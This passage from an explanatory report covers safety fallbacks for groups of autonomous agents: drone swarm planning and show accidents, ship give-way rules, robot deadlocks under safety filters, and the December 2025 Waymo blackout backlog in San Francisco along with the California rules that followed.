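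The committed trajectory is a safe fallback because the other drones receive it before the drone begins to fly it, since the drone waits at least as long as the message delay. When the drone announces a newer plan, the others keep the committed trajectory in memory and must avoid both until they learn which one it is flying. The trajectory ends in a hover, so a drone that keeps failing to find a new plan stops in a place the others are already avoiding. The Black-Box Simplex Architecture also keeps a plan in reserve, but that plan covers the whole group, while here each drone keeps its own.

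Reserving space for two trajectories leaves less room for the other drones. In a simulation with ten drones and ten moving obstacles, the average journey took 15.8 seconds with Robust MADER and 10.5 seconds with MADER.

### Collisions with and without the wait

Kondo and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each planner and each delay. Ten drones, with speed limits of 10 metres per second along each axis, swapped places across a circle. The table gives the percentage of runs without a collision:

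| Added message delay (milliseconds) | Robust MADER | MADER | EDG-Team | EGO-Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 34 |
| 50 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 27 |
| 100 | 100 | 87 | 99 | 27 |
| 200 | 100 | 72 | 99 | 48 |
| 300 | 100 | 70 | 99 | 29 |

Robust MADER and MADER differ mainly in how they handle delay, so the comparison between them is the most informative. MADER had some collisions even with no added delay because messages between programs on the same computer still take a little time. EDG-Team did almost as well as Robust MADER, but it switches to central, synchronised planning when drones are close together. EGO-Swarm, which like MADER has no central control, had collisions in most runs at every delay, so delay was probably not the only cause.

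The researchers set Robust MADER's wait 75 milliseconds longer than each added delay, which met the condition for the proof that drones would avoid collisions. Delays are less predictable on real networks. On a mesh network, where drones send messages directly to one another, the average delay was about 50 milliseconds but the longest was 483. The drones waited 50 milliseconds, and about a quarter of messages took longer. None of the 17 Robust MADER flights, at speeds of up to 5.8 metres per second, had a collision, but the proof did not cover those late messages. A wait of 483 milliseconds would have covered them all, but a drone at top speed travels 2.8 metres in that time before it can act on a new plan.

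Ten of the hardware flights compared MADER with Robust MADER, five flights for each planner. In each flight, six drones flew for a minute while communicating over a central network. MADER produced seven potential collisions and Robust MADER none, but the average stopping time per flight rose from 2.5 seconds with MADER to 9.7 with Robust MADER. One flight on the mesh network ended in deadlock.

A lost message is worse than a late one because waiting longer does not help. Robust MADER does not handle complete losses. In three flights, a hardware fault prevented one of the six drones from sending its trajectory. No drones collided, because this one still received the others' plans and could avoid them. The others could not plan around it, so its safety depended on finding a new path whenever one of theirs crossed its own. If two drones both stop receiving each other's messages, neither can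 avoid the other this way.

Kondo and colleagues describe an alternative called AsyncBVC, which tolerates delayed and lost messages and needs no limit on the delay. It restricts a drone's new trajectories using planes that separated the drone from its neighbours in the past. These old planes can rule out good routes, and AsyncBVC guarantees safety only at sample points along each trajectory.

### Swarm tests in 2025 and 2026

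Real swarms that plan their own paths are still small. *SwarmNxt* (2026) describes an open-source platform with six drones that swapped places through the centre of a circle, where they disturbed the air around one another. They then flew to random points around a circle 5.6 metres across. They had no collisions in about two hours of flight, despite message delays and the loss of 0.2% of data packets. This is good evidence that the planner works in ordinary radio conditions, but a loss rate this low does not test a real breakdown of the link.

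Simulations cover much larger groups. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) tested a safety filter that gives each drone a cell of space to move in. In one experiment, all 720 runs without the filter ended with collisions, while none of the runs with it did. Across all the experiments, drones under the paper's own controller overlapped in 5 of 21,088 runs, each time by less than 1% of a drone's diameter.

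In four of the five runs, swarms of 150 or 300 drones jammed. The cells repeatedly shrank to nothing, so the drones had to make the move that broke the limits least, as in ORCA. Some other methods of assigning drones to places in the formation made many drones wait in the same spot, which caused more jams and deeper overlaps, up to 17% of a diameter. Even a program that only assigns destinations can therefore affect how well the safety filter works.

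Civil collision avoidance standards are poorly suited to drone swarms, as they were to fighters in close formation. In a swarm, these standards would cause constant false alarms, according to *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026).

Outdoor tests usually have a second safety system. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) describes drones flocking inside a virtual arena 50 metres wide near Bordeaux. The researchers' program controlled the flocking, while a separate commercial system handled takeoff and landing and kept the drones within a geofence, a boundary set in software.

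### What a drone does when it loses its link or position

A drone's fallback options depend on what has failed. A drone that loses its radio link but can still determine its position can hover, return to its launch point, or continue with a stored flight plan. If it can no longer determine its position, it can't hover over a fixed point or find its way back, but it can still stay level and descend, so it usually lands where it is.

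At the Vivid Sydney festival on 25 May 2026, some drones in a swarm of 1,000 began failsafe landings because their positions had become less accurate, the show's operator, Skymagic, told the British broadcaster LBC. 89 drones came down in and around Darling Harbour. Six landed on boardwalks and a bridge, according to Cove, in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*. Nobody was hurt. Mejias and Roberts (2026), in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, report that radio interference was blamed. They argue that industry and regulators focus on preventing failures and much less on what an aircraft should do after one.

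The last resort is to cut the motors. In March 2025, one of 540 drones at a show in Durham, England, wrongly calculated that it was descending and climbed to correct this, probably because vibration from a worn motor had disturbed its sensors. At 196 metres it was outside the geofence and its motors cut out automatically. This ended the climb, but the area that the operator had kept clear of people was too small for a fall from that height, and the drone landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond it (AAIB, 2025).

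### Bringing a whole swarm home

Returning to the launch point is simple for a single drone. With ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, the drone climbs to a set height (15 metres by default), flies straight back to where it took off, hovers for a few seconds and lands. If every drone in a swarm uses the default height, they all fly back at the same height and their paths may cross.

Operators can give each drone a different return height. With 20 drones spaced 3 metres apart in height, starting at 15 metres, the highest would return at 72 metres. Like the cars' braking paths, these routes are fixed beforehand and need no negotiation. However, a drone already above its return height normally returns at its current height, so the spacing works only for drones that start below their return heights. A drone may also hit another while climbing to its return height.

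Drones also need to land in order, because one that reaches its landing spot early and descends from a high layer may hit another still crossing below. Landing the lowest layer first avoids this, and different hovering times can produce that order without any messages.

A light show has too many drones for each to have its own layer. The 500 drones that took off for a show in Melbourne in July 2023 flew as little as 1.5 metres apart. In separate layers at that spacing, they would have reached 750 metres, but the show had a height limit of 120 metres. Drones in large swarms therefore have to share layers and keep their paths apart within each layer, for example by all moving the same distance in the same direction.

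Battery life limits how long drones can wait to land. The Melbourne drones could perform for 16 to 18 minutes, and the show was to last about 10, leaving 6 to 8 minutes in reserve. Landing 500 drones at one per second would take more than 8 minutes, but landing them in ten layers of 50, half a minute apart, would bring the last layer down after about 5.

### Melbourne, 14 July 2023

The Melbourne drones had no sensors for avoiding one another. Each followed its own list of timed waypoints, so they stayed apart only while each was in the right place at the right time. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), describes what happened when strong wind made that impossible.

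The drones could fly in winds of up to 15.6 knots. The crew measured 14 knots at ground level shortly before launch but did not check the wind at show height, where it was more than twice the limit. The control computer displayed the wind speed affecting the drones, but the pilot did not know it did, and the software had no wind speed alarm.

Fifteen seconds after the first drones took off, 45 were out of position, but the swarm still set off automatically towards the show area. Within another 30 seconds, more than half of the drones reported errors, and some collided. The pilot ordered the swarm to hold position. His first command had no effect because he had not selected any drones, but five seconds later a second command reached all the drones that were still connected.

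Less than a minute later, the control computer lost contact with almost 400 drones in 20 seconds. At that point, many were holding position, some were returning to the launch site, and others were landing where they were. Seven of the drones still in contact were continuing the show. Of the 500 drones, 427 ended up in the harbour.

Each of these fallbacks can make sense for one drone, but nobody had planned for them to run together. A drone holding position could be in the way of one that was returning, and neither had a sensor to detect the other. Holding position was also a poor response because the drones were already failing to do so in the wind. The ATSB attributes most of the losses to failsafe modes that made the drones descend to the water. The operator has since introduced test flights to measure the wind at the show site and added several points in the launch sequence at which the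 crew can stop.

### Orlando, 21 December 2024

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the crew of a holiday show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, prepared 500 drones weighing about a kilogram each, then removed two after a restart. The drones did not rise in even layers, and some collided and fell as they moved into their first formation. One flew towards the audience and seriously injured a child.

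The final report traced the accident to the setup, according to WFTV's *NTSB: Multiple errors led to Lake Eola drone show crash* (2026). The pilot had placed the centre of the show about 5 metres from its correct position, so the software gave drones the wrong flight paths, and several crossed during takeoff. The show was also rotated by about 7 degrees, which moved it about 18 metres closer to the spectators. The geofence had a margin of 5 metres instead of the company's new standard of 1 metre because the pilot had not updated the laptop. The fence moved with the show, so it did not keep the drones far enough from the audience.

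After the collisions, the pilot let the show continue. He told the NTSB that this was the safest course, given the steps needed to pause the show and recover the drones, and the flight paths they would take. The remaining drones finished the programme and landed without further trouble. His decision resembles Robust MADER's rule of staying on the committed trajectory, but it had weaker support, because a drone running Robust MADER has checked its trajectory against those of the others, whereas the pilot's programme had just caused several collisions. Continuing worked partly because the surviving drones had already passed the stage where their paths crossed.

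## Who gives way, and what if nobody can move?

Staying on a planned path, as the Orlando pilot did, is safer when someone else is responsible for keeping clear. The collision rules for ships give one vessel that responsibility. When two power-driven vessels are on crossing courses and may collide, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side is the "give-way" vessel and must keep out of the way. It must act early and substantially, and avoid crossing ahead of the other if it can. The other, called the "stand-on" vessel, must keep its course and speed, according to the 1972 regulations quoted in an English judgment published by The National Archives.

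When two vessels are on crossing courses, only one can have the other to starboard, so both crews can work out the same roles from what they see. They don't need a tie-breaker like airliners' Mode S addresses. But they can still disagree about whether the rules apply. In the UK Supreme Court's first appeal about a collision at sea, Briggs and Hamblen had to settle two such questions.

### Why holding course is a duty

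Suppose two ships are heading for the same point at right angles, each a nautical mile away and travelling at 12 knots. They will collide in five minutes. If the give-way ship slows to 6 knots, it will still be half a nautical mile from that point when the other ship passes through it. If both slow to 6 knots, they will collide in ten minutes instead.

The stand-on vessel therefore helps by holding its course. Practical Boat Owner's *Stand-on vessel* gives the same reason, and adds that the rules grant no vessel right of way over another. This course serves the same purpose as a drone's committed trajectory in Robust MADER.

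The duty changes as the danger grows. IALA COLREG's *Rule 17* sets out the order:

1. At first, the stand-on vessel must hold its course and speed.
2. As soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not keeping clear, the stand-on vessel may act.
3. Once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision by itself, the stand-on vessel must act.

The older international rules, quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Defensive Seamanship*, had no middle stage. A crew had to hold course until the other vessel could no longer avoid a collision by its own action alone, even if that vessel was plainly ignoring its duty to give way.

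In the middle stage, both vessels may again act at once and cancel out each other's actions. A further rule reduces this risk. In the US version (FindLaw's *Action by stand-on vessel (Rule 17)*), a stand-on vessel that acts early should, if circumstances allow, avoid turning to port for a vessel on its port side. The give-way vessel will probably turn to starboard to pass behind, so a turn to port would bring the two together. The give-way vessel must still stay clear, whatever the other does.

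### Which satellite moves

Satellite operators can assign the roles by contract. In March 2021 NASA and SpaceX signed an agreement covering Starlink, SpaceX's constellation of internet satellites. Under the clause quoted in SlashGear's *SpaceX Agrees To Shift Starlink Satellites If NASA Collision Looms*, a Starlink satellite will try to move out of the way, and NASA will keep to its planned trajectory unless SpaceX tells it otherwise. The roles depend on equipment rather than position. Starlink satellites can manoeuvre autonomously, which the agreement published by NASA gives as a reason for closer coordination.

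Astronomy's *Who has the right of way in space?* describes the agreement as giving NASA the right of way, but it also restricts NASA. A NASA spacecraft that dodged without warning could move into the Starlink satellite's new path. The agreement allows for launch failures and for faults in a Starlink satellite's guidance or propulsion, since these can leave the satellite unable to give way.

Such a contract settles roles for only two operators. NASA has signed another safety agreement with AST & Science, covering the company's test satellite and planned constellation. Ten operators would need 45 agreements to cover every pair, whereas all ships can use the same rule.

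### How a safety filter stops two robots for good

Robots that rely on safety filters often have no assigned roles. Wang and colleagues noted in 2016 that robots with conflicting goals sometimes deadlocked. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, worked out how this happens.

Let two robots face each other on a line, with each one's goal behind the other. Each robot's normal controller commands a velocity straight towards its goal. The robots must stay a distance $D_s$ apart, and each has half of the pair condition. If $D$ is the distance between them, the filter limits each robot's speed towards the other to

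$$L = \frac{\gamma\,(D^2 - D_s^2)}{4D}.$$

With $D_s$ at 1 metre and $\gamma$ at 1 per second, the limit is 0.67 metres per second when the robots are 3 metres apart. It falls to 0.05 at 1.1 metres and to zero at 1 metre.

If the command is $w$ straight ahead, and the robot instead moves at $x$ forwards and $y$ sideways, the filter minimises

$$(w - x)^2 + y^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \le L.$$

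Any sideways motion makes the sum larger, so the answer is $y = 0$ and $x = L$. The robots creep towards each other and stop a metre apart. At that point the filter cancels the whole forward command, and nothing pushes either robot sideways. A step to the side would be safe and would let them pass, but the filter only measures how far an action departs from the command, not whether it helps the robots make progress.

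Grover and colleagues proved that two robots lined up like this always end in deadlock, even if one controller is much more aggressive than the other. The limit $L$ depends only on the gap, so a stronger command does not raise it. Three identical robots that start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and head for the opposite sides also get stuck. In general, the pull of each stuck robot's goal is balanced by the push of the robots exactly $D_s$ away. Grover, Liu and Sycara had already found this balance for robots with limited acceleration in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019).

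Two real robots rarely line up so exactly. With wheeled robots, sensor noise made the alignment hard to achieve, so the researchers had to stage a deadlock to test their remedy. Three real robots did get stuck without staging. Larger groups can also jam in more ways. The researchers counted one possible pattern of contact for two robots, four patterns for three robots and 18 for four robots.

A small random push can free the robots, but they may get stuck again, and the push may be unsafe. Grover and colleagues instead have the robots detect that they have stopped short of their goals, circle each other at exactly the safe distance until they swap places, and then drive on. They proved that two robots following this procedure reach their goals. Both robots must circle in the same direction. If one went clockwise and the other anticlockwise, they would move to the same side, like the two drones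 that both dodged north.

### Safety against progress

The 2020 simulation study *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers* measured how often control barrier functions lead to gridlock. Five agents had to cross an enclosed circular area with an obstacle in it. The study tested each policy on the same 100 random sets of starting points and destinations, then repeated the trials with a safety margin around each agent as large as that policy's worst violation in the original runs.

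| Policy | Average time until all arrive (seconds) | Gridlocks | Trials in which an agent had no permitted action | Gridlocks with added margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central computer chooses for everyone | 13.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each agent takes full responsibility | 17.4 | 3 | 27 | 11 |
| Each agent takes half | 17.3 | 4 | 32 | 5 |
| Each agent plans for everyone | 14.6 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Each agent plans for everyone and corrects its predictions | 12.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

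The averages leave out the gridlocked trials, so they flatter the policies that got stuck.

Taking full responsibility resembles defensive driving. The added margin nearly quadrupled gridlocks under this approach, but without the margin it was not reliably safe. Each agent assumed that the other would not accelerate, so when there was a little room to spare, both used all of it and collided.

The half split avoids this as long as every agent can do its half of the avoidance. An agent with no permitted action might brake instead, but the study gives a case where this fails. Two agents pass on either side of a third that is standing still. The middle agent has no action that satisfies both of its halves, so it brakes, which has no effect because it is already stationary. The other two still rely on it for half of the avoidance and hit it. Braking would have prevented the collision only if all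 three had braked together.

In the last policy, each agent calculates an action for every agent and carries out its own. It then compares what its neighbours did with what it had predicted, and allows for the difference in the next step. This policy did as well as the central computer and needs no messages, although each agent has to measure its neighbours' accelerations. The researchers found no case with many agents in which it broke the safety conditions, but they had no general proof that it never would.

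### Making a standstill unstable

Some newer methods still break deadlocks only after they occur. *FORMULA* (2026) describes four simulated robots that stall in front of an intersection until a detector shifts their target positions. Two methods from late 2026 instead guarantee that a stopped group will start moving again.

Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, use a table of weights to express who should yield to whom. Their robots drive along fixed corridors that cross, and a central computer chooses every robot's acceleration. For two robots with accelerations $u_1$ and $u_2$, the cost that the computer minimises includes the term

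$$u_m\,(q_{12} - q_{21})(u_1 - u_2),$$

where $u_m$ is the hardest braking, a negative number, and the $q$s are the weights. If $q_{12}$ is larger than $q_{21}$, the term is lowest when robot 1 accelerates more than robot 2, so robot 2 tends to yield.

To rule out deadlock, one robot must have the advantage over every other robot, and every normal controller must command a stopped robot to move forward. Rostomyan and colleagues proved that, under these two conditions, at least one robot gets a positive acceleration whenever the whole group has stopped. The safety condition cannot prevent this, because at zero speed it does not depend on acceleration. To stay safe, the robots need a larger margin around the crossing.

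The weights influence the order but don't fix it. In one simulation, the robot with priority failed 10 metres before the crossing and braked to a stop, and the robot that had been yielding went first. With a fixed order, the yielding robot would have waited forever. If the failure happens inside the crossing, the other robot stops at the edge and stays there. The proof covers any number of robots, but the simulations had only two.

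In *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026), each robot keeps to its path and changes only its speed, without a central computer or assigned priorities. It observes its neighbours and estimates which robot will reach each crossing point first. *LiveNet* (2024) had also used predicted arrival times to settle which robot passes first. Sinhmar and colleagues add a feedback loop, in which a robot that predicts it will arrive first speeds up, making it more likely to do so.

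Suppose two robots are exactly tied, and let $z$ be a small difference between their tendencies to speed up. Close to the tie, the difference changes according to

$$\tau \dot z = (g\lambda - \rho)\,z,$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale and $\rho$ is the rate at which a tendency fades. The gain $g$ sets how strongly a robot responds to what it sees, and $\lambda$ measures how much a change of speed alters the predicted arrivals. While the conflict is mild, $g\lambda$ is less than $\rho$ and the difference dies out. As the conflict becomes urgent, $\lambda$ grows until $g\lambda$ exceeds $\rho$. Any difference then grows exponentially, so one robot speeds up and the other slows down.

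Sinhmar and colleagues ran 250 simulations with groups of 4 to 32 robots. Every robot reached its goal and none came too close to another, while ORCA and two kinds of barrier-based filter did worse on both counts. In a test with six real robots, the passing order was too sensitive to starting positions to predict. Each robot's starting position differed by no more than 2.5 centimetres between two runs, yet the same robot passed first in one run and last in the other.

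The guarantee holds only if every robot runs the method, and it excludes head-on meetings, where changing speed cannot help. The two robots on a line would still need another program to plan a way around each other.

### One shield for each agent

Some agents choose from a short list of actions, such as moving one square or waiting, so a filter cannot slow them down slightly. Their equivalent of a safety filter is a shield, which blocks any action that could lead to a violation now or later. A central shield checks the combined actions of all the agents, which requires constant communication. Splitting it into a separate shield for each agent avoids this but can block useful actions.

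Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two agents and two actions, which can stand for waiting and going:

| | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 waits** | Safe | Safe |
| **Agent 1 goes** | Safe | Collision |

A central shield permits all three safe combinations of actions. If each agent's own shield permits only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does, neither agent is ever allowed to go, and the shields cause a deadlock.

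*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) shows how to split a central shield with less loss. For each situation, the algorithm starts from one safe combination of actions and adds actions one at a time, keeping each only if every combination it makes possible is safe. In the example, it might start with both agents waiting. It can then allow agent 1 to go, because agent 2 is only allowed to wait. After that, it has to reject "go" for agent 2, because both agents might go at once.

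Agent 1 now has what Melcer and colleagues call "right of way". Agent 2 has to wait even when agent 1 also waits, because agent 2 has no information about what agent 1 is about to do. If the algorithm had considered agent 2 first, the roles would be reversed.

In tests of the shields, two learning agents had to swap places on small maps. Each agent had five possible actions, for 25 combinations. The central shield allowed 23.3 of them on average and the separate shields 22.1, so right of way mattered only when the agents were close together. No collisions happened with either kind of shield, whereas agents without shields had up to 12 violations per 100 test runs.

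Melcer and colleagues concluded that neither kind of shield consistently performed better. However, when the agents started from random positions, those with separate shields scored lower on three of the four maps, by up to 8 points out of about 88. Separate shields scored higher in a different task, in which the agents had momentum but could not see each other's speed.

Adalat and colleagues recover more of the lost combinations by having agents make promises. If agent 2 promises always to wait, agent 1's shield can let agent 1 go. A program checks each set of promises as a whole beforehand, so two agents can rely on each other's promises. The agents then learn which approved set earns the most reward. The earlier *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) put the agents in a fixed order and let each rely only on the guarantees of those before it.

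### A ranking that changes

Central shields quickly become too large to compute because their size tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents. One shield for two agents on a grid had 71,130 states before Melcer and colleagues removed the redundant ones. Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating corrections only when agents are about to conflict (*Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2019).

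Agents that are close enough to communicate share the next few steps of their planned paths. Each agent has an onboard program that can change its path if there is a conflict, and the agents' ranking determines which ones give way. With 50 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, this took a few seconds per agent for each potential collision. Computing a central shield beforehand was impractical for more than four agents, even on a 5-by-5 grid.

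With a fixed ranking, an agent at the bottom might have to keep changing its path and never arrive. Raju and colleagues therefore let the ranking change so that every agent reaches the top within a finite time. Any two agents can work out which of them ranks higher from flags they hold themselves, and only an agent's own program may change its flags.

In a simple version of this idea for two agents, each has a flag that can be up or down. If the flags match, agent A goes first, and if they differ, agent B does. After passing, the agent that went first flips its own flag, which puts the other agent first.

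The agents that wait still lose time. Raju and colleagues proved a limit on how far any agent can deviate from its original plan, but the limit grows in proportion to the number of agents. If 50 agents had to pass through a gap one at a time and each took ten seconds, the last would wait more than eight minutes.

Agents may also hold different versions of the ranking. In the two-flag example, suppose A flips its flag but the message reaches B late. Until it arrives, A and B wait for each other. They lose time, but a late message cannot make them collide, because an agent flips its flag only to give priority away. If the message is lost, both will wait forever unless A repeats it.

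A ranking that a central computer sends out can fail more dangerously. If the computer moves B to the top and B gets the message before A does, both agents will act as if they have priority. Without a safety filter they may collide, and with one they may get stuck facing each other. Separate shields have a related problem if they lose track of the current situation. Melcer and colleagues prevent this by rejecting any action after which an agent could not identify the next situation from its own observations.

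Agents can agree on who gives way in every pair and still have no workable order. When three ships converge on one point from directions 120 degrees apart, each must give way to the ship on its starboard side and hold its course for the ship on its port side, and it cannot do both. Raju and colleagues' method prevents such cycles by always placing all the agents in a single order.

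## What happens when a whole fleet or network falls back at once?

Agents can also block one another when there is no conflict over who goes first. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Hundreds of driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, were in the affected area. When a Waymo car is unsure how to proceed, its fallback is to stop and ask a person for advice. So many cars did this at once that the human advisers could not keep up, and some cars stood in junctions and traffic lanes while they waited.

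### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns in order of arrival. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant, an employee who may be in another state or country, to confirm that it can cross. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* explains that the assistant sends advice but doesn't drive the car, which then normally proceeds by itself.

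Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, says the company introduced these confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but their burst of confirmation requests created a backlog.

Two filings to California's utilities regulator, one by Waymo (2026) and the other SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), give the sequence:

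| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First traffic lights go dark; Waymo's cars cope without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number, and answers slow down |
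| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a street near a fire |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, or nearly two per car on average. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

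The 1,593 stops are a poor measure of the harm. Waymo points out that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and the figure doesn't show how long each stop lasted. SFMTA counted 42 separate reported incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but missed some because its staff were too busy to record everything. Seven of the 42 involved cars blocking public transport, and one of these delayed a transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

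Suspending the service stopped new trips, but the cars already on the streets still had to park or return to their depots through junctions where the traffic lights were out. Waymo directed them to pull over and brought them back in waves to avoid adding to the congestion, much like landing a drone swarm in layers.

The city's emergency dispatchers had their own fallback for a stuck car: calling Waymo's hotline. They called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, so the same overload slowed help for both the cars and the dispatchers.

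There had been a warning during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The problem was addressed only after the mayor sent a text message.

### How the backlog grows

Remote assistance works well for a large fleet as long as few cars need it at once. Suppose the cars send 30 requests a minute and the assistants can answer 20. The backlog then grows by 10 a minute. After an hour 600 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait

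$$\frac{600}{20} = 30 \text{ minutes}.$$

If requests then fall to 10 a minute, the backlog takes another hour to clear. At a steady 19 requests a minute, no backlog would have built up, which may be why Waymo's checks had caused no trouble in smaller outages.

These figures assume that requests keep arriving at the same rate, but a waiting car sends no new ones. Suppose there are 900 cars and each needs confirmation after every 30 minutes of driving. At first they send 30 requests a minute. As more cars get stuck, fewer send requests, and the backlog levels off when 600 are driving and 300 are waiting. The driving cars then send 20 requests a minute, the most the assistants can handle, and each car waits 15 minutes for an answer.

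The queue is now stable, but a third of the fleet is stopped in the road. The assistants are answering at full speed, so a manager could not tell how bad the situation is from their work rate alone and would have to watch the number of waiting cars, or how long they have waited.

The Voice of San Francisco reported from the March hearing that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The company declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, so outsiders can't calculate how large a surge the team could handle.

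Hiring also looks like a costly remedy in this example, because answering 30 requests a minute would take 50% more assistants, who would have little to do on ordinary days. If the cars could handle a third of the cases without asking, the existing staff would be enough.

### One car's answer can depend on another's

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble.

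Waymo's timeline supports much of this. The cars managed for about five hours, and service continued for almost an hour after the requests surged. However, the software also determined when a car requested help and where it waited for the answer. Waymo had kept a rule that suited a small fleet as the fleet grew, and has since changed it. The design and the management of the fleet both contributed.

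Another possible explanation is a poor system for sorting requests and assigning them to assistants. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an essay on Stanford's internet law site, Smith speculates that this could create longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. Smith notes that some of the cars were blocking other Waymo cars. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent.

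Suppose car A is at the front of a lane with car B behind it, and B's request comes up first. An assistant confirms that B may cross, but B can't move until A does. By the time A gets an answer and leaves, the traffic at the junction may have changed, and B may have to ask again. Answering A first would have freed both cars. To choose the right order, the assistant needs to know which cars are blocking which, as well as see the view from each car.

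Nobody outside Waymo can tell how much this contributed on 20 December, because the company has not published how it ordered the requests. Waymo told the March hearing that it has since created a triage system for operational problems.

Waymo's other changes mostly reduce how often cars need to ask for remote help. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, so cars there send fewer requests about dark traffic signals. "They don't even need to reach out to remote assistance," its product director told the hearing, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. An internal alert also warns staff when such requests suddenly increase, so they can act before a long queue forms.

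One message to the fleet can replace hundreds of separate answers because the cars are all uncertain for the same reason. But a wrong message would affect every car in the region, whereas a mistake by one assistant affects only one car.

### Orders to a whole fleet

California has since given emergency officials a way to direct fleets. Under a law that took effect on 1 July 2026, an official can send a company an "emergency geofencing message", which names an area that its cars must leave or avoid. The company then has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet, according to the text on FindLaw. It must also answer emergency calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the situation of all its cars and be able to move or immobilise one.

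The two-minute limit applies to sending the order, and the cars may take longer to leave. At the fire on 20 December, the city sent messages to avoid the area at 5:32 and 5:37 pm, yet a Waymo car was still blocking a nearby street at 5:43. Ten minutes later, a dispatcher was still on hold. An order to leave doesn't work if a car has no way out, so the requirement to answer calls quickly matters just as much.

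Sending a fleet away can also cause congestion elsewhere. If 100 cars leave a closed area by the same two streets, they may block the fire engines coming in. The city has therefore asked for emergency planning as well as the power to give orders. SFMTA wants companies to write plans suited to the size of their fleets, test them in exercises with public agencies, and update them as the fleets grow.

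California rules adopted in April 2026 partly address this problem. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles can limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it, and companies must report when their cars become immobilised, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company's safety case, the structured argument that its cars are safe, must describe how quickly remote assistants respond and how the company tests its plans for incidents.

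The definition of a safe fallback still covers only a single car. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a "minimal risk condition" as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car stopped in the middle of a junction could fit this definition. Smith has argued for a minimum standard that would rule out pausing in a busy lane where a human driver would not.

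### When stopped cars run out of power

Three days after the law took effect, Waymo's electric cars got caught in traffic as crowds left San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. Some apparently ran out of charge and stopped in the road, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Waymo's staff and the fire department took several hours to get through the jam and remove them. This account is based on news reports and social media videos, and gives no count of the cars that ran out of charge.

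Xu and colleagues' filter uses braking to a stop as a provably safe fallback, but the proof concerns collisions and does not account for the car's battery. A stopped driverless car still drains its battery by running its computers and sensors. Eventually it has too little charge to drive away, and a person has to move it.

Suppose a car has 5 kilowatt-hours left, uses 2 kilowatts while stationary, and needs 3 kilowatt-hours to reach its depot. It can wait for one hour and still get there. After two and a half hours, it cannot move at all. Waiting for the jam to clear is therefore recoverable only for the first hour, even though the car's position and speed don't change when the hour ends.

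The jam also slows the recovery crews, who have to drive through the same traffic, and each car that runs out of charge adds to the jam. A company could reduce the risk by sending cars with low batteries home before a large event ends, while the roads are still clear.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

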